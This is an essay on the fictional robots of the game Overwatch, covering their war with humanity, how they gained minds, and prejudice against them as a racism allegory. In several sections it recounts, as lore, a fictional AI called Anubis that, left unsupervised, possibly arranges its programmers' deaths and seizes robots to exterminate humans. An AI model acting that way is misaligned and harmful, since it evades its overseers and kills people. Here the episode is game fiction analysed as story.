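# Overwatch's omnics: robot uprising, machine rights and prejudice in Blizzard's shooter

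## What omnics are and how their war with humans began

Omnics are the self-aware robots of *Overwatch*, a team shooter that the American studio Blizzard Entertainment released in 2016. The story takes place about sixty years in the future. A generation earlier, robots nearly wiped out humanity in a worldwide war called the Omnic Crisis. Omnics now live among the survivors, and ten years of films, comics and short stories have dealt with whether omnics are persons, how far they are to blame for the war and what humans owe them.

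Players can ignore all of this story. In a match, two teams of five or six people fight for control of a map, each person playing a "hero" with particular weapons and abilities. Several heroes are omnics, including Zenyatta, a monk, and Bastion, a leftover war machine. The maps and the heroes' chatter hint at a larger world, as with the anti-omnic graffiti in King's Row, a district of London. But Blizzard tells most of the story outside the matches, in animated shorts, comics, short stories, hero biographies and mock news articles. Lewis (2020), in an essay for the Australian museum ACMI, counted this spread across media among the game's advantages over its rivals.

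Blizzard continued the game as *Overwatch 2* in 2022. In February 2026 the studio announced that it was "officially dropping the '2'" (Gematsu, 2026) and began *The Reign of Talon*, a story about the terrorist organisation Talon. In its *Overwatch Spotlight*, Blizzard billed this as the game's first fully connected story to run for a whole year. The narrative lead, Moyer (2026), in *Overwatch*, described the decade before as one of "introductions, hints, and setups". The new story had ended by November, and the game's director, Aaron Keller, then admitted in a group interview that players easily miss pieces of a story told in so many places. Shepard (2026), in *What Overwatch Learned About Its Own Story In 2026*, added that half of the year's narrative had appeared in a webcomic on a separate app. The next season introduces Hudson, an omnic detective in a raincoat and the game's fifty-fifth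 hero, who arrives on 8 December 2026, according to Deleplace (2026), in *Le détective Hudson arrive dans Overwatch le 8 décembre*.

The story is scattered across different works, which makes it hard to find out what omnics did in the war. Blizzard has revised the canon (the story facts it treats as true) several times, and who is to blame differs between works from different years.

### Omnics, omniums and God programs

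The fictional Omnica Corporation created the omnics. In the companion book *Overwatch: Declassified*, as summarised by the fan-written Overwatch Wiki, the company monopolises the robot market, and its machines spread through homes and workplaces. People own the machines, which can learn within the limits of their programming but cannot make real decisions. Torbjörn Lindholm, an engineer who later helps found the organisation Overwatch, asks what will happen once machines can choose for themselves. Omnica replies that its robots are not sentient and probably never will be, and that it has built in fail-safes against rebellion.

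Factories staffed by humans, who need sleep, can't keep up with demand for omnics, so Omnica commissions automated factories called omniums to build them. Blizzard's *Overwatch is Back*, a mock newspaper report from late May 2016, describes omniums as huge plants made up of construction machines and self-improving software, with installations on every continent.

The meaning of "omnic" has changed. In 2017 Blizzard still used the word loosely for any robot in the setting. According to *Declassified*, people before the war used it for many types of robot, especially Omnica's humanoid models. In the story's present, it means the sentient people who emerged from the war, about nine in ten of them humanoid, and excludes robots without a will of their own. The change makes a statement like "omnics attacked humans" ambiguous, because "omnics" could mean robots in general or only the sentient ones.

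An omnic is a single robot, whereas a God program is a powerful AI system that manages infrastructure from a facility through networks. Before the war, God programs run much of the world's infrastructure, and they distribute food so efficiently that famine disappears. They can also take control of omnics, even against the will of those that have one. The most important God program here is Anubis, which runs from Cairo. Its designers gave it the job of conserving nature and finding land that people could farm without destroying the remaining wilderness. According to the Overwatch Wiki, they named it after the Egyptian god of death as a joke, because it was supposed to bring life.

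### The course of the Omnic Crisis

Omnica fails before the war starts. In the 2016 report, the omniums break down, independent analysts find that they will never deliver the promised growth, and investigators uncover fraud. The authorities dissolve the company and shut the factories without fully dismantling them.

The Overwatch Wiki's *Omnic Crisis* has the clearest account of what happens next. It combines the 2016 report with later works, chiefly the novel *Sojourn* (2022) and the animated series *Genesis* (2023). Anubis reaches the idle omniums through Omnica's old telecommunications system and spends months preparing. The first attack is in Lagos, where omnics turn on their owners. Attacks follow in London, Mexico City, Toronto and Hong Kong, and millions die.

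For about two weeks in *Sojourn*, the humans seem to be winning, at least in Canada. They have more firepower and control of the air, and the machines attacking them are mostly household servants not designed for combat. Soldiers retake Toronto and talk of being home by Christmas. Then purpose-built war robots march out of the omniums. These factories replace every loss, and the robots adapt to each new human tactic within weeks. According to Blizzard's 2016 report, no single country, whatever its army, can permanently shut down even one omnium.

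The United Nations responds by secretly gathering a handful of soldiers and specialists into a small strike team, Overwatch. In *Sojourn*, one of its members, the roboticist Mina Liao, notices that omnic tactics are shifting worldwide at the same time. She reasons that something must be collecting information and sending back orders, because each omnium faces different conditions and millions of robots talking to one another would produce chaos. Vivian Chase, a Canadian soldier, suggests that the orders come from a single outside source and that a factory cut off from it may stop. The team tests this at Detroit. Bombing the omnium or starving it of materials is impractical, so troops fight their way inside and close its internal access ports to block outside control. This works, and Overwatch begins searching for the source.

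After the victory in North America, the war continues elsewhere because Anubis counters every strategy. The war turns in the last part of *Genesis*, when Aurora, the first omnic to become self-aware, gives sentience to all the others in the Awakening. Anubis loses control of them, and many stop fighting or change sides. Overwatch destroys the command and control protocols in a series of raids and finally storms the facility in Cairo. The war lasts two years and, according to *Declassified*, kills more than a billion humans.

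Peace accords follow, but humans treat some surviving robots worse than others. They round up and destroy all but one of the Bastion combat units and nearly wipe out the Ravagers, which Anubis built to command its forces. The United Nations eventually recognises omnics as legal persons and forbids anyone to own them, but countries still dispute what that means in law. Australia grants its omnics land in the Outback. Settlers revolt against them, and the revolt ends when the local omnium explodes and irradiates the middle of the country. Omnics and humans live as equals in the African city of Numbani, but this is unusual. Nobody can build new omnics of the common humanoid type, so every death permanently reduces their population.

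### How the cause of the war changed

Almost none of the material about Anubis's part in the war existed when the game came out. According to the wiki, Blizzard's writers made up the Omnic Crisis as they developed the game and preferred to keep it vague so that fans could build theories. The developers came up with the omnics by designing Zenyatta first and then asking whether there were others like him.

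The earliest versions of the story give no reason for the uprising. In Blizzard's *Fading Glory*, a mock magazine profile from July 2015, the omniums "went rogue" and their robots tried to overthrow humanity. In the May 2016 report, the defunct factories "woke themselves back up", and the journalist stresses that the omnics made no demands and had no ideological motive. GameSpot likewise told new players of a "violent uprising by omnics", and a columnist at Blizzard Watch, writing when the hacker Sombra was the newest hero, was still asking what had activated the omniums.

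Parts of the later answer had already been published, however. The comic *Mission Statement*, which the Overwatch Wiki dates to 20 May 2016, features Anubis by name, and according to Blizzard's *Overwatch Digital Comic* announcement, an AI takes over omnic sentries in Egypt. The story is set long after the war, but it showed that such a program could seize omnics and left open whether one had done so before.

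Blizzard had planned to tell the full story in a graphic novel about the founding of the organisation, but cancelled the book. The writer Michael Chu explained that the studio had since "changed and expanded upon" its view of those events, according to a statement quoted in the encyclopedia article *Overwatch (digital comic series)*. Blizzard released the expanded version years later, in *Sojourn* and then *Genesis*.

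*Genesis* consists of three animated shorts of five to seven minutes, which Blizzard released on YouTube between 6 and 20 July 2023. They are styled as a documentary in which engineers, a general and an omnic author look back on the war, mostly from the human side. In the first part, *Dawn*, the omnics are what Prima Games' *Overwatch 2* review calls mere tools. In the second, *Innocence*, as esports.gg recounts it, Anubis takes over the production lines that Omnica abandoned and builds war robots of its own design, because it has concluded that ecological balance requires the end of humanity. The third, *Rebirth*, covers the Awakening and the victory. A TechRaptor reviewer read the first part as a cautionary tale about the current pace of AI. Xfire's *Find out how the Omnic Crisis happened in Episode 2 of Genesis* praised the storytelling but conceded that some viewers would find the series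 heavy on exposition; players had, however, lacked that exposition for seven years.

### Who was responsible

*How exactly did the Omnic crisis go down*, a thread on Blizzard's forum from before *Genesis*, shows how badly they missed it. The story seemed to say that omnics are as good as humans and hatred of them is irrational, but also that omnics started a war which nearly destroyed the world. The player who opened the thread could not reconcile the two, and asked whether omnics had fought for their freedom or a God program had forced them to fight. One reply said that nobody knew, inside the story or outside it. Others recalled talk of a hive mind, but weren't sure it was still part of the story after the graphic novel was cancelled. Another player found it odd that Blizzard keeps humanising omnics and then has players shoot them by the dozen.

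In the 2016 version, the omnics may have revolted deliberately, but the evidence is thin. People who rebel over a grievance usually name it, and the omnics named none. Their armies also go "inert" when Overwatch destroys the command and control protocols, which is even harder to reconcile with free choice. Volunteers who lost their headquarters might scatter or surrender, but they wouldn't switch off. Readers of the 2016 report therefore already had some reason to suspect that someone or something was directing the robots.

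The later canon confirms the suspicion, and it splits the attackers into two groups that recaps of *Genesis* tend to merge. Some were existing omnics, the servants and labourers of Lagos and Toronto, whom Anubis seized by remote control. The rest were war robots fresh from the omniums. Neither group chose to attack, and even "coerced" is too strong a word, since pre-war omnics had no minds of their own. In *Genesis*, omnics become sentient late in the war, and their sentience helps to end it. The common account reverses this sequence, with robots that wake up, resent their makers and revolt. When *Overwatch 2* introduced its leading omnic radical, Plante still wrote in *Ramattra is Overwatch's most important new character in years* that the robots become sentient, see the evil in humanity and start killing, and that God programs take control of them.

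Blame then shifts to Anubis, and perhaps to the people responsible for it. In *Declassified*, governments bicker about the climate and make little use of the God programs, partly because they fear the machines would pick winners and losers. Anubis watches this and comes to regard humanity as the main threat to its task. Then a ventilation failure kills its entire programming team, and for months nobody qualified replaces them. Left alone, Anubis plans a war of extermination while, according to the book, staying within its programming. It seems odd to blame a system without emotions for pursuing the goal its makers set when no one was supervising it. Those makers, and the institutions that left both Anubis and the omniums unattended, look at least negligent. But the book also allows that Anubis may have arranged the ventilation failure, in which case the lack of supervision was part of the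 attack. Decades later, investigators in the story are still studying the data and have not found out why Anubis turned against humanity.

After the Awakening, when omnics could choose for themselves, some kept fighting for Anubis. They are the only omnics in the war who can plainly be called guilty, and the wiki gives neither their number nor their reasons. Ramattra, a Ravager, is a harder case. Blizzard's lead narrative designer, Gavin Jurgens-Fyhrie, told Plante that Ramattra was shaken by having to "confront his own actions" in the war. The interview doesn't make clear whether he acted after the Awakening, in which case the actions were fully his own, or while Anubis was controlling his body, in which case it is doubtful in what sense they were his.

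*Genesis* also leaves the forum's other complaint unanswered. In the story's present, omnics are still attacking South Korea, and Russia is in what its people call a second Omnic Crisis. Anubis is locked up in Egypt, so something else must be controlling those omnics, or they must have motives of their own.

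## How omnics come to have minds, and whether they have souls

Omnics can only have motives of their own if they have minds. The story presents them as intelligent and self-aware, and as having souls, but it tends not to separate these three claims.

In Overwatch, a robot's intelligence is easy to establish but doesn't prove that it has an inner life. Anubis's robots learned and adapted without having minds. Even in the story's present, according to the Overwatch Wiki, the soldiers that the armed group Null Sector builds for its invasion don't count as omnics because they have no will of their own.

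The evidence that omnics are self-aware is mostly what they do and report. They disobey orders, quarrel with one another, dream and hold funerals. The evidence that they have souls is the belief of a religious order, the Shambali, and one odd fact about how omnics die.

### Aurora and the Awakening

BreezeWiki's fan-written *Aurora* gives the fullest account of the first omnic mind, drawing chiefly on *Declassified*, *Sojourn* and *Genesis*. Mina Liao's team at Omnica builds Aurora as its most advanced AI, whose cognition matches or exceeds a human's. The team isn't aiming for sentience and doesn't know what will happen when it switches her on. Aurora is curious about the world and about herself, and she has a moral code before she knows what she is. She regards Liao as her mother.

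Some of the engineers can't believe what they have made, but Aurora passes what Prima Games called "just about every test available". Tests can only examine behaviour, and Omnica's ordinary robots already behaved intelligently. To convince a sceptic, the tests would have to detect something more, such as wants that nobody had programmed. Liao is convinced and campaigns for Aurora to become a legal person, which a colleague in *Genesis* calls "career suicide". An American court agrees with Liao, which leaves Omnica with a product it cannot sell, and the publicity brings scrutiny that the company doesn't survive.

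Aurora then travels through India to find out what makes humans human. In esports.gg's recap of *Genesis*, she begins to wonder about her soul only after the court has declared her sentient, so the series treats being sentient and having a soul as separate questions. Nobody can tell her whether she has a soul, and she goes alone into the Himalayas to look for an answer. She settles in an abandoned temple, where the Shambali monastery later stands.

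Liao spends the rest of her life trying to explain and repeat what happened. Her best theory is that a subatomic particle passed through one of Aurora's circuits at exactly the right moment. If so, the first omnic mind arose by accident, not through Liao's skill or any effort of Aurora's.

During the war, Liao notices that Anubis cannot control Aurora, and she reasons that other omnics would also break free if they were sentient like her. She believes that many models, including some that Anubis designed, already contain the necessary components. Her team finds only one way to make them sentient. Aurora must connect to the world's omnics much as Anubis does, and a global pulse will then carry her consciousness into all of them, repeating the original accident "a million times over". Omnics with suitable hardware will echo the pulse and become sentient. The power required will almost certainly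 destroy Aurora's mind.

Liao spends weeks looking for an alternative while the casualties mount, until Aurora takes her aside and tells her to go ahead. For a fraction of a second, every omnic shares a single consciousness and hears Aurora's farewell. She tells them that being born frightened her, that they have one life and that they should "choose well". They choose differently, which is good evidence that she gave them their own minds rather than copies of hers.

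This explanation partly conflicts with older canon. Aurora resists Anubis because she is sentient, so other sentient omnics should be able to resist too. But the Overwatch Wiki cites the hijacked sentries in *Mission Statement* (2016) as proof that God programs can still take over independent omnics. Perhaps those sentries never awakened, or perhaps Aurora passed on her sentience but not her immunity, in which case an omnic can be fully self-aware and still lose control of its body.

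### The older story of the monks

Blizzard added Aurora later. In its original biography of Zenyatta, which fans preserve in the Overwatch Archive, the story begins with a group of outcast omnics who experience "a spiritual awakening" some years after the war. They abandon their preprogrammed lives and found a monastery in the Himalayas. After many years of meditation, they conclude that they are more than artificial intelligences and that they have souls, as humans do.

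Readers could easily take this as the story of how robots became persons, since Blizzard had given no other. Blizzard Watch's *Overwatch Robots with Soul* (2016) retold it and asked whether a robot can have a soul, then predicted that a game about team combat would probably never answer the question. Blizzard developed Aurora's story in the 2020 short story *Stone by Stone* and has since changed the biography to match. The current version, Blizzard's *Zenyatta*, drops the words "spiritual awakening" and puts Aurora at the centre of the monks' teaching, but it keeps the preprogrammed lives.

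The two accounts are mostly compatible. Aurora's pulse explains how omnics became self-aware, and the monks, already self-aware, then meditate on what they are and come to a belief about it. Neither version of the biography has to be read as saying that meditation created their minds.

If the Awakening freed these omnics during the war, it is harder to explain why they were still living preprogrammed lives years later. Perhaps they were able to choose but had not yet done so. A factory omnic might well stay there after waking up, having never known anything else. The Overwatch Wiki mentions factory omnics in London who walked out after the war, explaining that they had "heard the music" and wanted to find meaning in life. They sound like people quitting a job, and the first monks may have left their preprogrammed lives in the same way.

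Whether omnics were given their minds or earned them affects which of them count as people. If self-awareness came from meditation, an omnic that had never meditated might not be a person, and humans could demand proof from each robot. If self-awareness was given to them, every omnic that received it would count as a person whatever it had done since, just as humans do without having earned their consciousness.

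But Aurora's gift was also arbitrary. It reached only omnics with the right components, so which robots became persons depended on how a company and a hostile AI had designed them. Aurora also couldn't ask for their consent, because they had no minds before the pulse. Parents can't ask their children's permission either, but the omnics awoke as adults in the middle of a battle. According to BreezeWiki, some of them regarded self-awareness as a curse and fought to be rid of it.

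### Zenyatta, the soul and the Iris

Zenyatta is the game's main advocate for the idea that omnics have souls. He left the Shambali over how they spread their message, and now he wanders the world helping individual people. One of his students is Genji, a ninja whose body is largely mechanical after a near-fatal duel with his brother. Zenyatta teaches him to accept that body as a strength. The lesson follows from Zenyatta's motto, "True self is without form", because if a robot can have a soul, a human doesn't lose his by having a machine's body.

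Christie Golden's *Stone by Stone* presents the belief to an outsider, Satya Vaswani, an architect who builds with solid light and fights as the hero Symmetra. The Vishkar Corporation sends her to an Indian temple after its construction work destroys a statue of Aurora there. According to the Overwatch Wiki's *Stone By Stone* page, she is told to give the village whatever it wants. Zenyatta invites her to stay. She puts on a temple robe, meditates and watches omnic priests cook for hungry villagers, though the priests themselves cannot eat.

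Symmetra tells Zenyatta she hadn't realised omnics could die, because she assumed machines could replace their parts. He agrees that in theory they can, but adds that "replacement parts have yet to be found for a soul", whether human or omnic.

His answer rests on the fact that, in Overwatch, mechanics can repair an omnic's body, but an omnic that has died does not come back. Zenyatta calls what is lost a soul, though it could equally be a delicate physical state. If omnic minds began with a freak event inside a circuit, a repaired circuit might work perfectly and still have no mind. People have drawn both conclusions from human death too. Zenyatta's reply does show Symmetra that a machine isn't necessarily replaceable, and in the end she mends the broken statue with golden light instead of making a new one.

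The Shambali also believe in the Iris, the level of being to which they think Aurora ascended. They revere her, though not as a goddess, and try to reach the Iris themselves. The Iris was once a purely religious idea, but in *Declassified*, as BreezeWiki summarises it, it is an anomaly that Aurora's pulse left behind, so the monks have been venerating something physically real. When Zenyatta credits the Iris for his ability to float, Sigma, a hero who is an unstable astrophysicist, replies, "We've met", according to a fan transcript in The Omnic Talking's *Sigma (Interactions)*.

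However, an anomaly does not prove that anyone has a soul. A player in the forum thread *What if "The Iris" is a ploy to keep Omnics compliant?* suggested that the Iris is a program that makes omnics docile. Another player objected that Zenyatta and his former leader, Tekhartha Mondatta, both believe in the Iris and still disagree about what to do. That rules out direct control, but not a subtler influence. Mondatta's teaching that humans and machines are one within the Iris is a better objection, because humans have no such program installed.

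Zenyatta is less solemn about this than his followers. One of his lines in matches is "Do I think? Does a submarine swim?" It alludes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. Dijkstra thought both were disputes about the meaning of words. Zenyatta also quotes Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which treats thinking as the one thing a person can't doubt. Together the two jokes cover much of the philosophical dispute, because an omnic can't regard its own thinking as a matter of definition, though an observer may.

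### The monk in play

Players meet these beliefs mainly through the abilities of the monk Zenyatta. His Orb of Harmony heals one ally at a time, and his Orb of Discord makes one enemy take 30% more damage. His strongest ability, Transcendence, lasts six seconds. It makes him invulnerable, doubles his speed and heals allies within ten metres by 400 points a second, according to the Overwatch Wiki. He can't attack while it is active, so he can only protect people.

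A blog essay, *Overwatch Character Analysis*, argued that the player has to adopt some of Zenyatta's ideals to play him well, because he must keep choosing between healing and harm. This is persuasive up to a point, but Zenyatta is also one of the deadliest healers in the game and does more damage than many heroes whose job is killing. In Stadium, a mode with extra upgrades, players can buy Circle of Strife, which makes Transcendence put an Orb of Discord on every enemy in range. The Overwatch Archive says that the harmony and discord orbs are explicitly not canon as game mechanics. They express an idea about Zenyatta but aren't evidence that he is right about souls.

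### A borrowed religion

Zenyatta looks Buddhist, and Blizzard drew on many sources for him and his order. The Overwatch Archive compares the lights on his forehead to the marks on the heads of Buddhist monks, and the extra arms that appear during Transcendence to those of Avalokiteśvara, a thousand-armed figure of compassion. One of his beads carries the character for "zen". The name of his order, the Shambali, probably comes from Shambhala, according to BreezeWiki's *Shambali*, while Zenyatta and Mondatta are named after *Zenyatta Mondatta*, an album by the rock band The Police.

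Joong-Gon Lee and Tae-Gu Lee, writing in the *Journal of Korea Game Society*, called the design a pastiche of robots and Tibetan Mahayana Buddhism. They argued that because many American players were unfamiliar with Buddhism, the developers emphasised the novelty of a robot having any religion at all. The Shambali's doctrine supports this argument. Buddhist teaching generally denies that anyone has a permanent soul, so a Buddhist robot might be expected to argue that humans lack one too, which would also make the two species equal. The Shambali instead claim that omnics have the kind of soul Christians attribute to humans, an idea Western players will recognise at once.

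Shahryar Rizvi's criticism in *Kill Screen* was harsher, but it concerned Zenyatta's costumes rather than his Buddhism. Two costumes dress him as spirits from Middle Eastern folklore, and Rizvi found that they relied on European images of those spirits and came close to stereotype.

### Bastion

Unlike Zenyatta, Bastion cannot argue for his own mind, because he only beeps. The last of the wartime combat units, he lay damaged in a German forest for over a decade. In the animated short *The Last Bastion* (2016), a small bird named Ganymede accidentally switches him on while building a nest on him. He explores the woods with obvious delight until a woodpecker's tapping, which sounds like gunfire, sets off his combat programming and he shoots the trees to pieces. He begins to march on a distant city, but remembers the war and turns back into the forest with the bird.

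Nathan Grayson at Kotaku and Kris Ligman at Fanbyte both saw post-traumatic stress in this, and Ligman found it moving. Their reading depends on Bastion's body language, but the animators made him tremble so that viewers would see emotion. His decision to turn back is stronger evidence because it goes against what he was built to do. In the comic *Binary* (2017), the engineer Torbjörn, who has good reason to distrust omnics, sees Bastion resist his combat programming again and takes him in.

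A sceptic could argue that damage merely weakened one of Bastion's programs and let another take over. Before Blizzard introduced Aurora, Blizzard Watch attributed his gentleness to lost combat programming and perhaps to his years among animals. Later canon offers another explanation. The Awakening came months before the war ended, and Bastion fell in the last days of the war, so the pulse may have reached him while he was still fighting. Blizzard has also adopted a more personal pronoun for Bastion. Michael Chu said in 2017 that the studio called Bastion "it", but *Overwatch 2* uses "he".

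### Orisa and Echo

Efi Oladele, an eleven-year-old inventor in Numbani, builds Orisa from a wrecked security robot and gives her a personality. Orisa comes from neither the war nor an omnium. She means well but makes mistakes, such as smashing a car to help an old woman cross the street. In Endless Mode's *5 Reasons Why Overwatch’s Orisa Is Accidentally An Afrofuturist Icon* (2017), Chris Kindred enjoyed her inexperience and noted that it was still unclear whether she was an omnic or "just a robot with an advanced AI".

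It is still unclear which robots count as omnics. Game Rant excluded Orisa and Echo because humans had made them, but included Bastion while noting that humans had originally made his kind too. If being made by humans rules a robot out, Aurora would not be an omnic either. The player who distrusted the Iris assumed that Orisa was an omnic.

The confusion comes from two definitions of "omnic" that used to cover the same robots. Orisa qualifies if omnics are robots with free will and intelligence, but she was built a generation too late to be one of the people who emerged from the Awakening. If she really is self-aware, then Efi, a child, has managed what Liao failed to do in a lifetime. Omnics would then have less reason to fear extinction, since someone could learn Efi's method. If Orisa isn't self-aware, the character players have grown fond of over the years is only a very good imitation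 of a self-aware robot.

Liao herself built Echo, whom BreezeWiki describes as Aurora's successor. Echo's speciality is copying other heroes, which also raises the question of whether she understands what she imitates. When she copies Bastion, she puts one of his beeps into words, as Pedro Peres reported at Dot Esports in 2020, so she has apparently understood something that humans can't. Her line "A submarine can't swim" answers Zenyatta's joke, and The Omnic Talking's *Echo (Voice Lines)* traces it to Dijkstra too.

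### Hudson and the choice of a body

Omnics used to express themselves mainly through clothes and possessions, much as humans do, but Hudson, the new detective, has a trench coat that is part of his body. The art director Dion Rogers told Shepard (2026), in *How Noir Films, New York City, And A Critical Role Star Helped*, that the team didn't want an omnic in a detective costume. Rogers explained that omnics can choose such frames "when they decide their profession or who they want to be". Hudson also has a dented face and frayed wires for hair, because he has been searching for missing friends and neglecting himself.

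So far this is only a designer's remark, not part of a story, but it fits well with what Zenyatta tells Symmetra. Only an omnic's frame can be replaced, not the person inside, so a world that can still make new bodies can run out of omnics. The remark fits less well with the Awakening, when only robots with the right components gained minds. Some of that hardware presumably has to move with Hudson whenever he changes frames, but Blizzard hasn't explained which part.

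## Prejudice against omnics and its reading as racism

Omnics in the story's present have minds, but many humans treat them as though they don't. According to the Overwatch Wiki, humans call them "tin cans" and "warbots". The second insult is also inaccurate for omnics that used to be nannies or factory workers, because the real warbots were models designed for combat.

Blizzard's artists depicted this prejudice before its writers had settled the history behind it. An early painting by Laurel Austin, styled as a magazine cover, shows a little girl grieving over her omnic nanny, who has been gunned down. According to the wiki, the idea behind that picture came to define much of the setting's history, and the graffiti in King's Row also predates a firm backstory. Blizzard portrayed omnics as victims before deciding exactly what they had done, which may explain why their victimhood fits so badly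 with their past actions.

### Insults, graffiti and the Scrapyard

Players hear the prejudice from the heroes. In a 2019 essay for Phenixx Gaming, Dari Bazile named Torbjörn, the Russian soldier Zarya and the Australian bomber Junkrat as omnic-haters. All three make disparaging remarks to omnic heroes, even those on their own team, and have hostile lines for Numbani, a city where humans and omnics get along.

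In King's Row, omnics live underground, beneath a London they helped build, and the United Kingdom denies them basic rights. According to PlayStation Blog's *Exploring the Origins of Overwatch Uprising*, Blizzard set its 2017 event *Uprising* there, seven years before the story's present, partly to explain how the district came to look as it does. According to Blizzard Watch, anti-omnic attackers in Hollywood assault the omnic film producer Hal-Fred Glitchbot, and Overwatch has to protect him. American criminals still sell omnics and use them as gambling stakes, although both are now illegal. Most countries offer omnics manual work at best.

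Some establishments also bar omnics from games of chance because they calculate probabilities so easily. That rule is at least based on an ability omnics have, while no trait of theirs explains why they should have to live under a street.

The worst treatment is in Junkertown, a settlement in the ruined Australian Outback. Its people throw omnics into an arena called the Scrapyard and watch their destruction for fun, which is murder if omnics have minds. Bazile described these events as death battles.

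Unlike those in London's King's Row, omnics in Numbani have equal rights and can do the same kinds of work as humans. The robot hero Orisa looks like a local, since her design draws on the city's mixture of Yoruba and Congolese dress, as Endless Mode noted. Numbani's omnics went through the same war and the same Awakening as London's, so the nature of omnics alone can't explain the segregation in King's Row. Still, some omnics in the comic series *London Calling* are wary of human culture because they fear losing what makes them omnic.

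### Torbjörn and Zarya change their minds

Torbjörn distrusted omnics long before the war. According to the Overwatch Wiki, he argued that anything humans made would pick up their worst traits, and he allowed no domestic robots in his home. When Anubis turned the robots of Gothenburg on their owners, his house was the safest in the city. Omnics had no minds at that time, so he was objecting to a technology, and events proved him right. The same attitude became prejudice against people only after the Awakening. By then he also had a personal grudge. In Istanbul, omnics still loyal to the defeated Anubis opened fire on his team, and he lost his left arm and right eye in the battle.

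In *Binary* (2017), the comic in which Torbjörn takes Bastion in, villagers in northern Sweden want to hunt the robot down, although he has attacked nobody. Torbjörn tells them their rifles are useless and that he will deal with Bastion himself. He finds Bastion helping beavers build a dam and tries to provoke him, but Bastion only offers him some wood. When the police start shooting, Torbjörn turns on them the device he had brought to trap Bastion.

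Torbjörn is not yet won over. He warns Bastion that they are not friends, and on the way home he sometimes looks away on purpose, hoping that the robot will draw a weapon and give him an excuse to destroy it. Bastion never does. After months of this, Torbjörn comes to support integrating omnics into human society, and he tells an interviewer that humans owe them a duty of care "for forcing them into existence". Bastion's good behaviour could vindicate only Bastion, but this duty extends to every omnic, including the badly behaved ones, much as parents owe something to a difficult child.

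Zarya has personal reasons for her prejudice against omnics. According to the Overwatch Wiki, she comes from a Siberian village on the front line, her father died in the war, and she has destroyed hundreds of omnics as a soldier. In the comic *Searching*, covered by Blizzard Watch's *New Overwatch Zarya comic* (2017), the industrialist Katya Volskaya sends her to find the hacker Sombra. She follows the trail to Numbani, where she is annoyed to see humans and omnics living together and discovers that her contact, the hacker Lynx Seventeen, is an omnic. In a synopsis printed in GameSpot's *Next Overwatch Comic Is About Zarya; See A Preview Here*, the studio said she would have to rethink her view of omnics as "uniformly evil".

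When Zarya and Lynx corner Sombra in a warehouse, a program Sombra planted in Lynx makes the omnic collapse, and the building is a minute from exploding. Zarya lets Sombra go and saves Lynx. Asked why, she says she doesn't know, and that a few days earlier she might have killed Lynx herself. She then returns to Russia to fight the omnics there. She now distinguishes the omnics attacking her country from omnics in general. This is a smaller change than Torbjörn's, but probably the right one for a soldier under fire. She also knows that Volskaya secretly gets technology from omnics to fight the Siberian omnium.

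Bazile still listed both of them as omnic-haters in 2019, two years after the comics, because players could still hear the old insults in matches. *Overwatch 2* has at least one newer exchange, quoted in ESTNN's *The Best Ramattra Interactions in Overwatch 2 So Far*. Brigitte prompts her father, Torbjörn, to say something to their teammates, and he awkwardly tells the omnic Ramattra that he looks forward to working with him. Ramattra replies, "How gracious of you."

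### The allegory and the immigration reading

Bazile described the omnics as "a big racism allegory", and many of the examples above only make sense as one. Put as an argument, the allegory runs roughly as follows:

1. Omnics are persons, with minds and interests of their own.
2. Humans insult, segregate and kill omnics for being omnics, whatever the individual omnic has done.
3. Racism is wrong because it treats persons badly for belonging to a group.
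4. Therefore hatred of omnics is wrong for the same reason that racism is.

As an allegory, the story should also lead players who dislike what Londoners do to omnics to recognise the same thing when people do it to one another. That requires omnics to resemble real victims of racism in the ways that matter, and most of the criticism is about whether they do.

Mic proposed a more specific reading in 2017, after the release of the comic *Uprising*. In the comic, the Overwatch commander Gabriel Reyes calls a group of omnic hostage-takers extremists, and his colleague Ana Amari corrects him, saying they are terrorists. Reyes answers that they have support because of how the British treat omnics, who built the cities and "did the jobs that humans didn't want to do" but received neither rights nor citizenship. Mic read this as a comment on immigration in the United States and Europe, where people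 accuse immigrants of stealing jobs that few locals want and give them little credit for what they build. Mic thought it could not be a coincidence that Reyes is Mexican-American.

The speech does sound like that debate, especially in its mention of citizenship. But unlike immigrants, omnics were manufactured by companies and owned by customers, so Bazile's description of London's omnics as slave labour is closer to their history.

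Mic called the idea that immigrants steal jobs a xenophobic misconception. In the companion book *Declassified*, however, a number of people lose their jobs to omnics before the war, so a reader who reads omnics as immigrants will find the misconception confirmed. Whether omnics are owed for uncredited labour also depends on when they did the work. They had no minds before the Awakening, and it is hard to see how anyone could owe them wages for work done then. Omnics who worked afterwards were persons, and since London's factories still used omnics after the war, Reyes has a point about at least some of them.

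### Whether humans have good reason for distrust

Bazile objected mainly that Blizzard keeps giving humans valid reasons to distrust omnics. In the canon of 2019, the omnics had risen up without a motive and killed on a vast scale. According to the biography of Baptiste, then the newest hero, the uprising orphaned 30 million children. Omnics were still fighting in Russia and attacking South Korea. Nobody knew why the first war had started, so people couldn't rule out another. Bazile contrasted this with real racism, which rests on ideology and power, and added that an uprising against human abuse would at least have been justifiable.

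The essay also attacked the choice of robots as victims. It argued that the humans of *Overwatch* already treat one another as equals, so the game skips real racism and addresses the rights of machines instead. In *Bewildered by the Apparatus*, Evans criticised the human cast on related grounds, without discussing omnics. According to Evans, half of the human heroes are women and half are white, and Blizzard maintains this balance as it adds characters. Evans argued that the studio uses this diversity to build brand value but leaves out the politics that go with it.

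An allegory doesn't have to replace stories about real people, and some players may see a bigot's reasoning more clearly when they have no stake in the victim. Still, Blizzard can't answer this second complaint by revising the story of the war, because the complaint doesn't depend on who started it.

The complaint about distrust is easier to answer. Even in the 2019 version, omnics who had hurt nobody were not to blame for what others had done. Lynx Seventeen, for example, did not wrong Torbjörn as the robots that opened fire in Istanbul did. People in the story also blame omnics for things they haven't done. In the comic *Destroyer*, Torbjörn hears that a lone omnic is wrecking a city, but he climbs inside the giant machine and finds an old human friend at the controls. Such examples are arguments against hatred and revenge, but weaker ones against distrust, which is a guess about what omnics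 might do next and doesn't require anyone to be guilty.

*Genesis* (2023) strengthens the omnics' case considerably by making Anubis responsible for the war. The robots that attacked Lagos were under its control and so not to blame, and humans can guard against the war's cause. Bazile, writing in 2019, could not have known this. But some omnics kept fighting after Overwatch shut Anubis down, and Overwatch had to send its team as far as Wellington and Baltimore to stop them. In the story's present, some omnics go rogue during Null Sector's invasion, and it is unclear from the wiki whether they do so willingly.

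If some distrust is reasonable, it would justify measures that make another war less likely, such as guarding Anubis and keeping the omniums shut. The Scrapyard has no connection with safety. Making omnics live under King's Row and denying them a vote do nothing to prevent a God program from seizing them, and if Reyes is right about why the hostage-takers have support, such treatment even makes violence more likely.

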